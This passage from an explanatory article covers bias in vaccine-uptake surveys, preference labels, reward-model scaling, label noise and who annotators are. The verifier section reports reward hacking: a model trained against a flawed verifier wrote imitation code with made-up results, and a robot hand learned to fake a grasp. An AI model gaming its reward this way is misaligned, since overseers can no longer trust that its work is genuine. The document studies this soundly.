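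Some of the error may also be measurement bias. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they personally knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one possible answer. In their reply, *Big data, big problems*, Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, suggest that unvaccinated people may find the second question easier to answer honestly, since they can say they know someone else who has had the vaccine. Nobody tested the two wordings on the same population, but wording can have a large effect. Bradley and colleagues describe an experiment by the polling firm YouGov in which two versions of a vaccination question gave answers about 14 points apart within a single poll. As with the election surveys, the correlations above include any measurement bias.

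Knowing a survey's error in the vaccination rate does not tell us its errors in willingness and hesitancy. Every adult was either vaccinated, willing to be, or hesitant, so a survey that overstated the vaccinated share by 17 points understated the other two groups by a combined 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that if the missing people were mostly hesitant, 31% to 33% of adults were hesitant in May, almost double what the surveys reported. If the missing people were mostly willing, hesitancy was about as reported, but up to 21% of adults wanted a dose and were still unvaccinated. A health department would respond to the first situation with persuasion and to the second with more clinics.

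### Trends and rankings

Reinhart and Tibshirani agree that their survey overestimated uptake. They say they built it to detect sudden local changes in COVID-19 symptoms, which requires many responses from each county every day but can be done despite a bias that changes slowly. A poll of 1,000 people has about 20 respondents per state, too few to detect such changes. Bradley and colleagues respond that the Delphi Group had still published national estimates of uptake, and that the survey also got the trend wrong because its error grew as vaccination spread.

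The error could have grown without the survey getting worse. In a simplified example from *Big data, big problems*, half of all adults are keen on vaccines. They are four times as likely as the others to answer the survey and, at any given time, twice as likely to have had a dose. Keen people then make up 80% of respondents, and the estimate is always 1.2 times the true vaccination rate. When the true rate rises from 15% to 60%, the estimate rises from 18% to 72%, so the error grows from 3 points to 12. The data defect correlation also roughly triples, even though both groups are as likely to respond as before. Bradley and colleagues make the same point about the correlation in their methods section.

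In Yang and colleagues' data, the true US vaccination rate rose from 15.6% to 61.9% between early February and mid-May 2021, while the Facebook survey's estimate rose from 20.7% to 76.9%. The estimated increase was 1.21 times the true increase.

Yang and colleagues asked how large a random sample would match the Facebook survey on questions other than the overall rate. For changes over time, they define the effective size as the size of each of two random samples, one taken at the start and one at the end. The last row of the table applies this definition to the whole period.

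| Quantity, US Facebook survey | Error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Share vaccinated in a given week (median) | 13 points | 15 |
| Change from one week to the next (median) | 0.7 points | 10,113 |
| Gap between women and men (median) | 3 points | 1,999 |
| Change over the whole period | 9.9 points | 38 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same bias. If $e_t$ is the survey's error in week $t$, the error in a weekly change is $e_t - e_{t-1}$, which is small whenever the bias moves slowly. A weekly change estimated from two random samples of 10,000 would have a typical error of about the same size, but the estimates would be too high in some weeks and too low in others, so the errors would largely cancel over three months. The Facebook survey's weekly errors mostly had the same sign, so they added up. The true rate rose by about 3.6 points a week on average, so an error of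 0.7 points is about a fifth of the change being measured. The survey was good at showing when vaccination sped up or slowed down, but much less good at showing what share of people had been vaccinated.

Estimates of relative change, such as "10% more vaccinated people than last week", are even more accurate, with an effective sample size of 18,012. If the survey always reports 1.2 times the true number, that factor cancels when one week's figure is divided by the other's.

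How accurately a biased survey ranks states depends on whether its bias is similar in all of them. Bradley and colleagues measured agreement with the CDC ranking on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. The Facebook survey scored 0.31 in late March and 0.78 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that most states had vaccination rates between 20% and 40% in March, so ordering them would have been difficult even with an accurate survey. In their simulation, a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to match the accuracy of the Facebook ranking in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Those samples are far larger than 10 people, but they are still far smaller than 250,000 because the bias differed between states.

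Their evidence on trends within states is weaker. They report correlations mostly above 0.8 between the survey's estimates and the CDC figures over time, but cumulative vaccination can only rise, and any two rising series will be strongly correlated. Their results on infections are more convincing because cases rise and fall. For much of the pandemic, states where more respondents knew someone who was sick also had more reported cases.

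From late July 2021, the trend in both large surveys diverged from the CDC count. The surveys showed almost no new first doses, while the CDC count kept rising. By late November the surveys and the count agreed, but only because the rising count had caught up with the surveys' nearly flat estimates. The CDC may have recorded some second or booster doses as first doses, which would account for part of the divergence.

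### The survey in India

Facebook ran the same survey in India, where about 25,000 people responded each week. Yang and colleagues compared it with the government's vaccination records and with a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week by CVoter, an Indian polling organization. From May to September 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points (median 39) and the CVoter survey by an average of 14 (median 16). The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the CVoter survey.

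In India, 40% of adults were active on Facebook, compared with 87% in the United States. Even after weighting, 74% of the Indian respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of adults in the census. The CVoter sample closely matched the census on age, gender, education and rural residence, and 55% of the people contacted took part, slightly more than for Axios–Ipsos. Its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points, so a good response rate and a sample that looks representative do not guarantee an accurate estimate.

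The median data defect correlation was 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the United States, although the error in percentage points was about three times as large in India. Yang and colleagues take the higher correlation to mean that selection bias was worse in the American survey, but the correlation also depends on the share of the population recorded, which was far smaller in India.

Estimates of weekly changes were again much more accurate than estimates of levels. Their median error was 0.3 points, and the effective sample size rose from 2 for levels to 1,922 for changes, or 2,929 for relative changes. However, the bias varied between 24 and 43 points over the four months.

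### Which errors a comparison cancels

Preference pairs are comparisons too, and the same reasoning applies to them. Write an annotator's impression of answer $y$ as

$$s(y) = v(y) + c + b(y),$$

where $v(y)$ is the answer's value on reflection, $c$ is an error that is the same for every answer to the prompt, and $b(y)$ is an error that depends on features of the answer, such as its length. The difference between two answers is then

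$$s(y) - s(y') = \big[v(y) - v(y')\big] + \big[b(y) - b(y')\big].$$

The common error $c$ cancels out. A strict annotator who would rate every answer two points too low makes the same choices as a lenient one, which is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of ratings.

The error $b$ cancels only if both answers have the same features. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and its length adds 0.5 to the impression it makes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators choose the longer one 62% of the time, however many labels they give. If both answers were equally long, the share would be 50%. In the vaccine surveys, the overestimate was similar for women and men, so it mostly cancelled in the gap between them. But the overestimate grew with the vaccination rate, so the change measured from February to May still contained error.

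The same rule applies to selection bias. If the people who give feedback like all answers more than other users do, comparisons remove that difference, but a stronger preference for long answers still affects every pair where the lengths differ.

Comparing answers side by side may also make $b$ larger. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open language models as judges. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, and in about 9% when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions that the judge had to check, so a tie was correct. The judges gave ties in 85% to 93% of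 cases when they scored the answers separately, and in 2% to 7% when they compared them directly.

Part of this advantage may come from the coarse scale. A judge who gives most answers the same score will rarely be swayed by style, but will also miss small differences in quality. Nobody independently checked the quality of the rewritten answers in the first test, so the rewriting may have improved some of them. Separate scores also bring back the common error $c$, because raters use the same scale in different ways.

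## Reward models trained on simulated labels without systematic error

With human labels, researchers seldom know how good an answer really is, so they cannot separate a reward model's own errors from errors in the labels. A simulation avoids this problem by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. Those scores determine which answer in each pair is better, and they are later used to grade the trained policy's answers. The labels therefore have no systematic error, and anything that goes wrong is either random error or learner error.

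### The gold-reward design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these pairs. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection, which samples N answers from the policy and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest.

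They measured optimization pressure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which describes how far a probability distribution has moved from its starting point. For best-of-N selection, $K = \log N - (N-1)/N$, so picking the best of 100 answers gives $K \approx 3.6$.

As $K$ grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection the curve was close to $\sqrt K\,(\alpha - \beta\sqrt K)$, where α reflects the early gain and β the later decline. Because the labels were correct, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to learner error. The small reward model is fairly accurate on ordinary answers, but strong selection favors unusual ones that its training data did not cover.

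More labels reduced this error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, while four times as many new comparisons did substantially better.

### A scaling law for comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their labeler is a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the learners trained on its labels are reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, built 300 answer pairs for each, and trained learners on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained learner, they tried best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts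 and recorded the highest average gold score.

The gain over the starting policy grew roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

Curves of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain.

The proof treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so no policy can do better on average than to pick the best of those $n = 2M$. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds the average, or zero if none does. For any $t > 0$,

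$$e^{tE[Z]} \le E\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+n)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the maximum with a sum over all $n$ answers. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $E[Z] \le \log(1+n)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log(1+n)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+n)}$. This bound grows slowly with $n$ because extreme draws from a bell curve are rare.

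By a similar argument, the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever the number of labels. A policy held to $K = 2$, roughly equivalent to picking the best of 20 answers, can gain at most two standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable. Comparing every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers uses $M$ comparisons and gives a full ranking. Choosing from the top of that ranking comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large.

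The table shows what the formula predicts when $K$ does not bind.

| Comparisons | log M | Gain relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| 6,000 | 8.7 | 1.17 |
| 60,000 | 11.0 | 1.31 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 150 million | 18.8 | 1.72 |

Five hundred times as many labels buy about 40% more gain, and another five hundredfold increase buys about 22% on top of that.

These percentages come from the theory, not from measurements. The fitted curves have a free intercept $a$, so they test only the shape of the growth, not the ratio. The full bound replaces $2M$ with $2pM$, where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The table in effect sets $p$ to 1. If $p$ were 0.01, the bound would rise by 84% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A small $p$ is plausible because the gains kept rising throughout the experiment. The highest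 $K$ was about 8, and with $p = 1$ that limit would have stopped the gains at a few thousand comparisons.

The exact shape of the growth is also uncertain. For the smallest learner, $\log M$ explains 99.0% of the variation, almost as much as $\sqrt{\log M}$ at 99.2%. A straight line in $M$ explains only 57%, which rules out fast growth. Some of the gain may come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons, because each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

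### Why random label noise keeps the same form

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawing each at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, but the same curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

In a set of $m = \sqrt{2M}$ answers where every pair has one label, each answer can be scored by its share of wins. An answer's expected share rises with its true quality. The actual shares vary by chance, but with high probability they all lie within $\sqrt{2\log m/(m-1)}$ of their expected values. That margin is 46 percentage points for 600 comparisons, 13 points for 300,000 and 5 points for 30 million. As it shrinks, only answers of nearly equal quality remain in the wrong order, and choosing the worse of two such answers loses little quality. Noise therefore lowers the guaranteed gain at a given $M$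 by a constant factor, and even that loss becomes negligible in very large datasets.

The argument assumes that expected wins rise with true quality. If annotators also favor long answers, the margin of error shrinks just as fast as labels are added, but the ranking converges to the wrong order.

### Random and systematic errors compared

Experiments show that classifiers can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits. For each correctly labeled image, they added 100 with random labels, so about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 from pure guessing. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test images. The random labels were spread evenly over the digits, so they roughly cancelled out and left a small surplus of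 correct labels. A model can therefore be far more accurate than its labels, which also matters when weaker models train stronger ones.

The network needed more data to reach the same accuracy when the labels were noisier. To reach 90%, it needed about 22,000 labels in total when random labels outnumbered clean ones by 10 to 1, and about 510,000 at 50 to 1.

Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the correct one. A classifier only has to find the most common label, so with enough data a consistent error does no harm as long as the correct label outnumbers it. Bias can more easily change the majority in preference labels, because there are only two options and users are almost evenly split on many pairs. If 52% of users prefer answer B, a five-point bias toward A would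 reverse the majority.

Random label flips cannot reverse a majority preference. If each label flips with probability $\eta$ below one half, a true share $s$ becomes $\eta + (1-2\eta)s$, which is closer to 50% but on the same side. The same formula converts a classifier's true error rate into the error rate measured on noisy labels. With 20% flips, true error rates of 10% and 20% are measured as 26% and 32%. The better classifier still has the lower measured error, and Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this is why learning from such labels works. But the gap shrinks to 0.6 times its true size, so detecting it takes about $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many labels.

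Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two kinds of error at the same rate in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They trained a model to sort messages, for example by department, on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Clean examples that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 20% changed to a random wrong option | 83.5% | about 1,100 |
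| 20% changed to one fixed, easily confused option | 79.4% | about 455 |

The systematic errors reduced accuracy by twice as much. Each noisy result comes from a single training run, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the difference. The correct label had an 80% majority in both noisy datasets, so a larger dataset could in principle have overcome either kind of error.

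More data helps translation models less when the errors in that data are systematic than when they are random. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained English-to-German models on up to 512 million sentence pairs. When data are the bottleneck, the loss (a measure of prediction error) falls as $D^{-p}$, where $D$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is here a fitted exponent. Random damage, such as deleted words and scrambled characters, left the exponent at about 0.3. The researchers also replaced the English sentences with machine translations of the German ones, whose mistakes repeat whenever a topic or phrase recurs. The exponent then dropped from about 0.28 to 0.19, so doubling the data cut the loss by 12% instead of 18%, and the loss leveled off at a higher value.

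Training on randomly damaged data also led to a higher final loss than training on clean data, and Bansal and colleagues do not know why. One likely reason, at least for damaged German sentences, is that a translation model predicts probabilities and so learns how often the damage occurs. With enough data, random error does not prevent a model from finding the best answer, but it can still distort the model's estimates of how probable each answer is.

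### Errors that a policy can learn to exploit

The difference grows when a policy trains on the faulty signal and chooses its own answers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, a verifier (a program or another model) marks each answer as right or wrong. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, if the verifier randomly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average reward gained by being correct is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. With both rates at 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still favors correct answers.

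In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested random and systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems, with new problems at every training step. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers also only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

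Systematic acceptance of wrong answers did lasting damage. By about step 50, a verifier that passed near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving. With a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python", the model began to write imitation code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct number led to worse results than accepting them on both sides, even though it covers half as many wrong answers.

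Using a correct verifier on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but preventing collapse required one on every second step.

### What agreement with the labeler leaves out

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the same model labels the pairs and grades the results. The scaling curves therefore measure how well a learner reproduces the labeling model's preferences. Gao and colleagues note that their design does not capture the mismatch between labels and what people want, and cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. They also warn that the results may not transfer to human annotators, because reward models resemble one another. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. The section on style biases covers scaling on real votes.

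A small simulation in *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines true quality separately from the labeler's judgments. Each answer is a list of 20 numbers $x$, and its true quality is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$. A biased teacher labels 5,000 pairs of answers using $(w + \mu v)\cdot x$, where $v$ is a fixed wrong direction of length 1 and $\mu$ sets the size of the bias. As in the million-label example, more teacher labels reduce the variance but not the bias. When $\mu$ was 0.4 or less, the 5,000 teacher labels still gave better results than 50 unbiased ones, because the random error from only 50 labels was larger than the teacher's bias.

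Suppose that μ is 0.5, that $w$ is also a unit vector and is perpendicular to $v$, and that the 20 numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve. With unlimited labels, the learner agrees with the teacher on every pair but with the truth on only 85%. If $v$ stands for length, then 80% of any gain that the teacher measures is quality and 20% is extra length.

The split between quality and length is the same at every dataset size. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 600 to 300,000 labels raises both the gain in quality and the unwanted gain in length by 40%. The teacher's scores would follow the same square-root curve as an unbiased labeler's. However many labels the teacher supplied, the policy would get about 89% of the quality that the same number of unbiased labels could have given it.

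## Who the annotators are

In the simulations, a single model supplied all the labels, so the choice of annotators did not matter. Human annotators have different opinions, so the average label depends on who is in the pool. A developer can get more data by asking the same people for more labels, hiring more people from the same source, or recruiting from a different source. Only recruiting from a different source can change the value that the average label approaches as the data grows.

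### Documented pools

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and OpenAI favored those who agreed with its own researchers at least 75% of the time. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

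Other early pools were about as small, and a few people often did most of the work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to about 30 regular workers. Half came from the freelancing site Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons. They took on more work and were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model trained to answer questions by searching the web, 5 of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data.

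Later projects recruited more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants chatted with 21 language models and rated the answers. They included British and American samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The dataset as a whole still leans toward white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

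*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 of the annotators.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a still larger pool to rank models rather than train them. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, they had 23,404 British and American members of Prolific compare 28 models in conversation. They set quotas for 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. All three authors work for Prolific.

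Less is public about the annotators behind commercial models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports that large AI companies hire annotators through outside vendors and that some labeling platforms have tens of thousands of workers. These reports rarely identify who worked on which task.

### More labels, more people or different people

Suppose a chatbot's users form two equal groups. People in one group prefer blunt advice (answer A) to gentle advice (answer B) on 70% of prompts, and people in the other group do so on 30%. The target, the average over all users, is 50%. The developer hires annotators from a vendor whose workforce is 80% from the first group and 20% from the second. Their labels approach

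$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%.$$

To see what each kind of extra data does, write the $j$-th label from rater $i$ as $L_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}$. Here μ is the average for the vendor's workforce, $a_i$ is the gap between this rater's usual rate and μ, and $e_{ij}$ varies from one label to the next. Averaging over $k$ raters with $m$ labels each gives

$$\bar L = \mu + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i a_i + \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}.$$

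If the raters are independent draws from the workforce and the $e_{ij}$ are independent too, the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}.$$

The between-rater variance $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much people's usual rates differ, and the within-rater variance $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much one person's labels vary. More labels per person reduce only the within-rater variance's contribution to the standard error. In the example, $\sigma_b^2 = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.0256$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. With 40 raters, the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{0.0256/40}$, or 2.5 percentage points.

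| Workforce | Raters | Labels each | Standard error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 40 | 25 | 2.9 | 12 | 12.3 |
| 80/20 | 40 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 12 | 12.3 |
| 80/20 | 4,000 | 25 | 0.3 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 50/50 | 40 | 25 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 50/50 | 4,000 | 25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same 40 people barely changes the error. Spreading those labels over 4,000 people almost eliminates the random part of the error, but the total error is still 12 points. Forty people from a balanced workforce produce a much smaller error than 4,000 from the skewed one.

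Once the 40 people have been hired, their 2.5-point error floor behaves like a bias. The error is random only in that hiring a different 40 people would have produced a different one. As long as the developer keeps the same team, each new batch of labels repeats that team's leaning.

By the same calculation, if ρ is the correlation between two labels by the same rater, $km$ labels are as precise as $km / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ labels from separate people. In the example $\rho = 0.0256/0.2356 \approx 0.11$, so the 100,000 labels from 40 people are as precise as 367 from separate people. If instead 70% of one group and 30% of the other always preferred A, ρ would be 1, and every label after a person's first would add no information on this question.

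The next table applies the ρ from the example to three public datasets, using Zhang and colleagues' counts. HH is the dataset Anthropic published from its early work.

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Comparisons per person | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | about 1,050 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | about 9,500 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | about 29,400 |

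Nobody has measured ρ for these datasets, and it varies by question. It is near zero where everyone judges alike, such as when one answer is plainly wrong, so more labels from the same person are nearly as good as labels from new people. But on matters of taste, PRISM could be far more informative than HH, even though it has a sixth as many comparisons.

The last column also assumes that every rater supplies the same number of labels. If rater $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the labels, the between-rater term becomes $\sigma_b^2 \sum s_i^2$. In WebGPT, 5 of 56 people supplied half of the data, so $\sum s_i^2$ is at least 0.055. The random error from differences between raters is therefore at least as large as it would be with 18 equal contributors.

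Ouyang and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicts the choices of people it has not learned from. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. OpenAI also hired contractors who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. More contractors like these would apparently have made only a small difference. But the additional contractors came from the same vendors, so the results provide little evidence about users whom those vendors do not reach.

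Kirk and colleagues used real ratings to compare the effects of pool size and composition. They drew groups from their census-matched samples, let each group select the model it rated highest on average, and checked how well other people liked that model. Smaller groups made poor choices more often. Groups of 100 American men chose models that the American sample as a whole liked less than the models chosen by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white Americans chose at least as well as representative groups for the sample as a whole, but their choices were worse for participants who were not white. An average over all users can therefore hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model won at most 45% of the time when participants saw its answers alongside those of other models.

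### Weighting the pool to match the users

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, weighting can repair the 80/20 pool without new labels. Each label gets a weight equal to its group's share of the users divided by its group's share of the pool. That is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for the large group and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for the small one, and the weighted average is

$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 30\% = 50\%.$$

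The repair makes the average somewhat less precise because it now depends heavily on a few people. In this example, the within-rater error is as large as it would be with 64% as many labels from a balanced pool.

Weighting works here because the annotators in each group are typical of the users in that group. Suppose instead that people who take online labeling jobs like blunt answers more than other people in their group do, so that annotators prefer A 76% of the time in the first group and 36% in the second. The raw average is then 68%, and the weighted average is 56%. Weighting removes the 12 points of error from the mix of groups but leaves the 6 points from selection within them, as it did in the vaccine surveys.

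Weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose annotators in both groups like blunt answers 12 points less than users in the same group do, so their rates are 58% and 18%. The raw average is still 50%, the correct figure, because this error cancels the error from the unrepresentative mix of annotators. Weighting corrects only the mix, which moves the estimate to 38%.

OpenAI's screening is a clear case of selection within groups. Contractors who ranked answers as the researchers did were more likely to get the job, whatever their age or nationality. In Meng's terms, the screening creates a correlation between whether a person's judgments are recorded and what those judgments are. Weighting by age and nationality cannot remove that correlation. The same concern applies to Petrova and colleagues' study. Its weights correct for the overrepresentation of any age or ethnic group, but every participant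 had chosen to join Prolific and take part in paid studies.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weighting the labels also corrects the model trained on them. Using 3,000 tweets that real annotators had marked as offensive or not, the researchers simulated a population split equally between two types of people. One type was less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. They varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points, then trained language models on four versions of the data.

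| Version | Less sensitive raters per tweet | More sensitive raters per tweet | Label bias if types differ from the average by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | −10 points |
| Skewed, with more labels | 9 | 3 | −15 points |
| Adjusted by PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 0 |

We can derive the last column from the design if we ignore tweets whose probabilities reach 0% or 100%. Adding three labels per tweet from the annotator type already in the majority increases the bias by half.

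Eckman and colleagues measured calibration, the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of annotators who called it offensive. This gap grew for the skewed versions as the two types of annotators disagreed more, but stayed close to the representative version's gap for the adjusted one. The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, was about the same for all four versions, because a ten-point shift in probability rarely changes a yes to a no unless opinion on the tweet is nearly even. Reward models are more vulnerable to the problem because they turn the probabilities themselves into scores.

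The method did not help with hate speech, which annotators reported in only about 17% of the labels. It did better on the 360 tweets where opinion was closely divided. The simulation also tests weighting under ideal conditions, because each annotator's type is known and the two types explain all the differences between pools. Eckman and colleagues point out that in practice weights reduce bias only if the traits used to calculate them are related to the labels. Developers also need reliable population figures for those traits and honest answers from annotators.

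### Opinions that models express

Researchers can also look for a skewed pool by comparing a trained model's opinions with survey results. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. For each question, they calculated how far a model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match a group's answers, and converted the average distance into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

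On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback generally matched the public less well than models trained without it, and they best matched groups that were more liberal, educated and wealthy.

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (no feedback training) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
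| text-davinci-003 (feedback training) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

The later model matched all three groups less well, and its match with very conservative people fell about twice as much as its match with liberals. Part of the overall decline came from the model's nearly unanimous answers. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, which does not match any large group of people.

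The shift is consistent with InstructGPT's contractors being young and educated, but Santurkar and colleagues did not vary the annotators, so their results cannot show that the choice of annotators caused it. Some mismatches must have other sources, because all nine models represented people over 65 poorly, including those that had no feedback training.

The multiple-choice method also has a weakness. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models tended to choose the answer labeled A. When the researchers averaged over all orders of the answers, most models without feedback or instruction training gave each answer about the same probability. Such a model seems to represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, regardless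 of its training data. The researchers found this pattern in opinion surveys too. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the answers in different orders, but this does not rule out the problem, because random answers also look the same in any order.

Zhang and colleagues compared models' written replies with people's choices among written replies, instead of using multiple-choice questions. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using samples that YouGov matched to each national population. Participants saw everyday prompts with four replies, some of which reflected opposing values, such as religious and secular comfort for a grieving person. People's preferences varied widely in every country. But all 21 models tested in English wrote mostly secular replies that emphasized personal freedom over security, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' preference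 scores. GPT-4o classified the models' replies and agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the exact coverage figure is uncertain.

This uniformity also limits what annotators can teach a model. In most cases, none of four replies sampled from a model in the usual way expressed traditional values. An annotator who would have preferred such a reply has no way to record that preference. Because this selection bias is in the replies, adding annotators from more religious communities does not help if they see the same four.

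To test a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained models on preference data in which a judge model always chose the reply closest to a given value. Fine-tuning on ordinary replies barely moved the models toward that value, even when the replies came from a mix of 21 models. When the researchers asked a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether models can learn a preference, not whether people would like the result.

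### Task layout and working conditions

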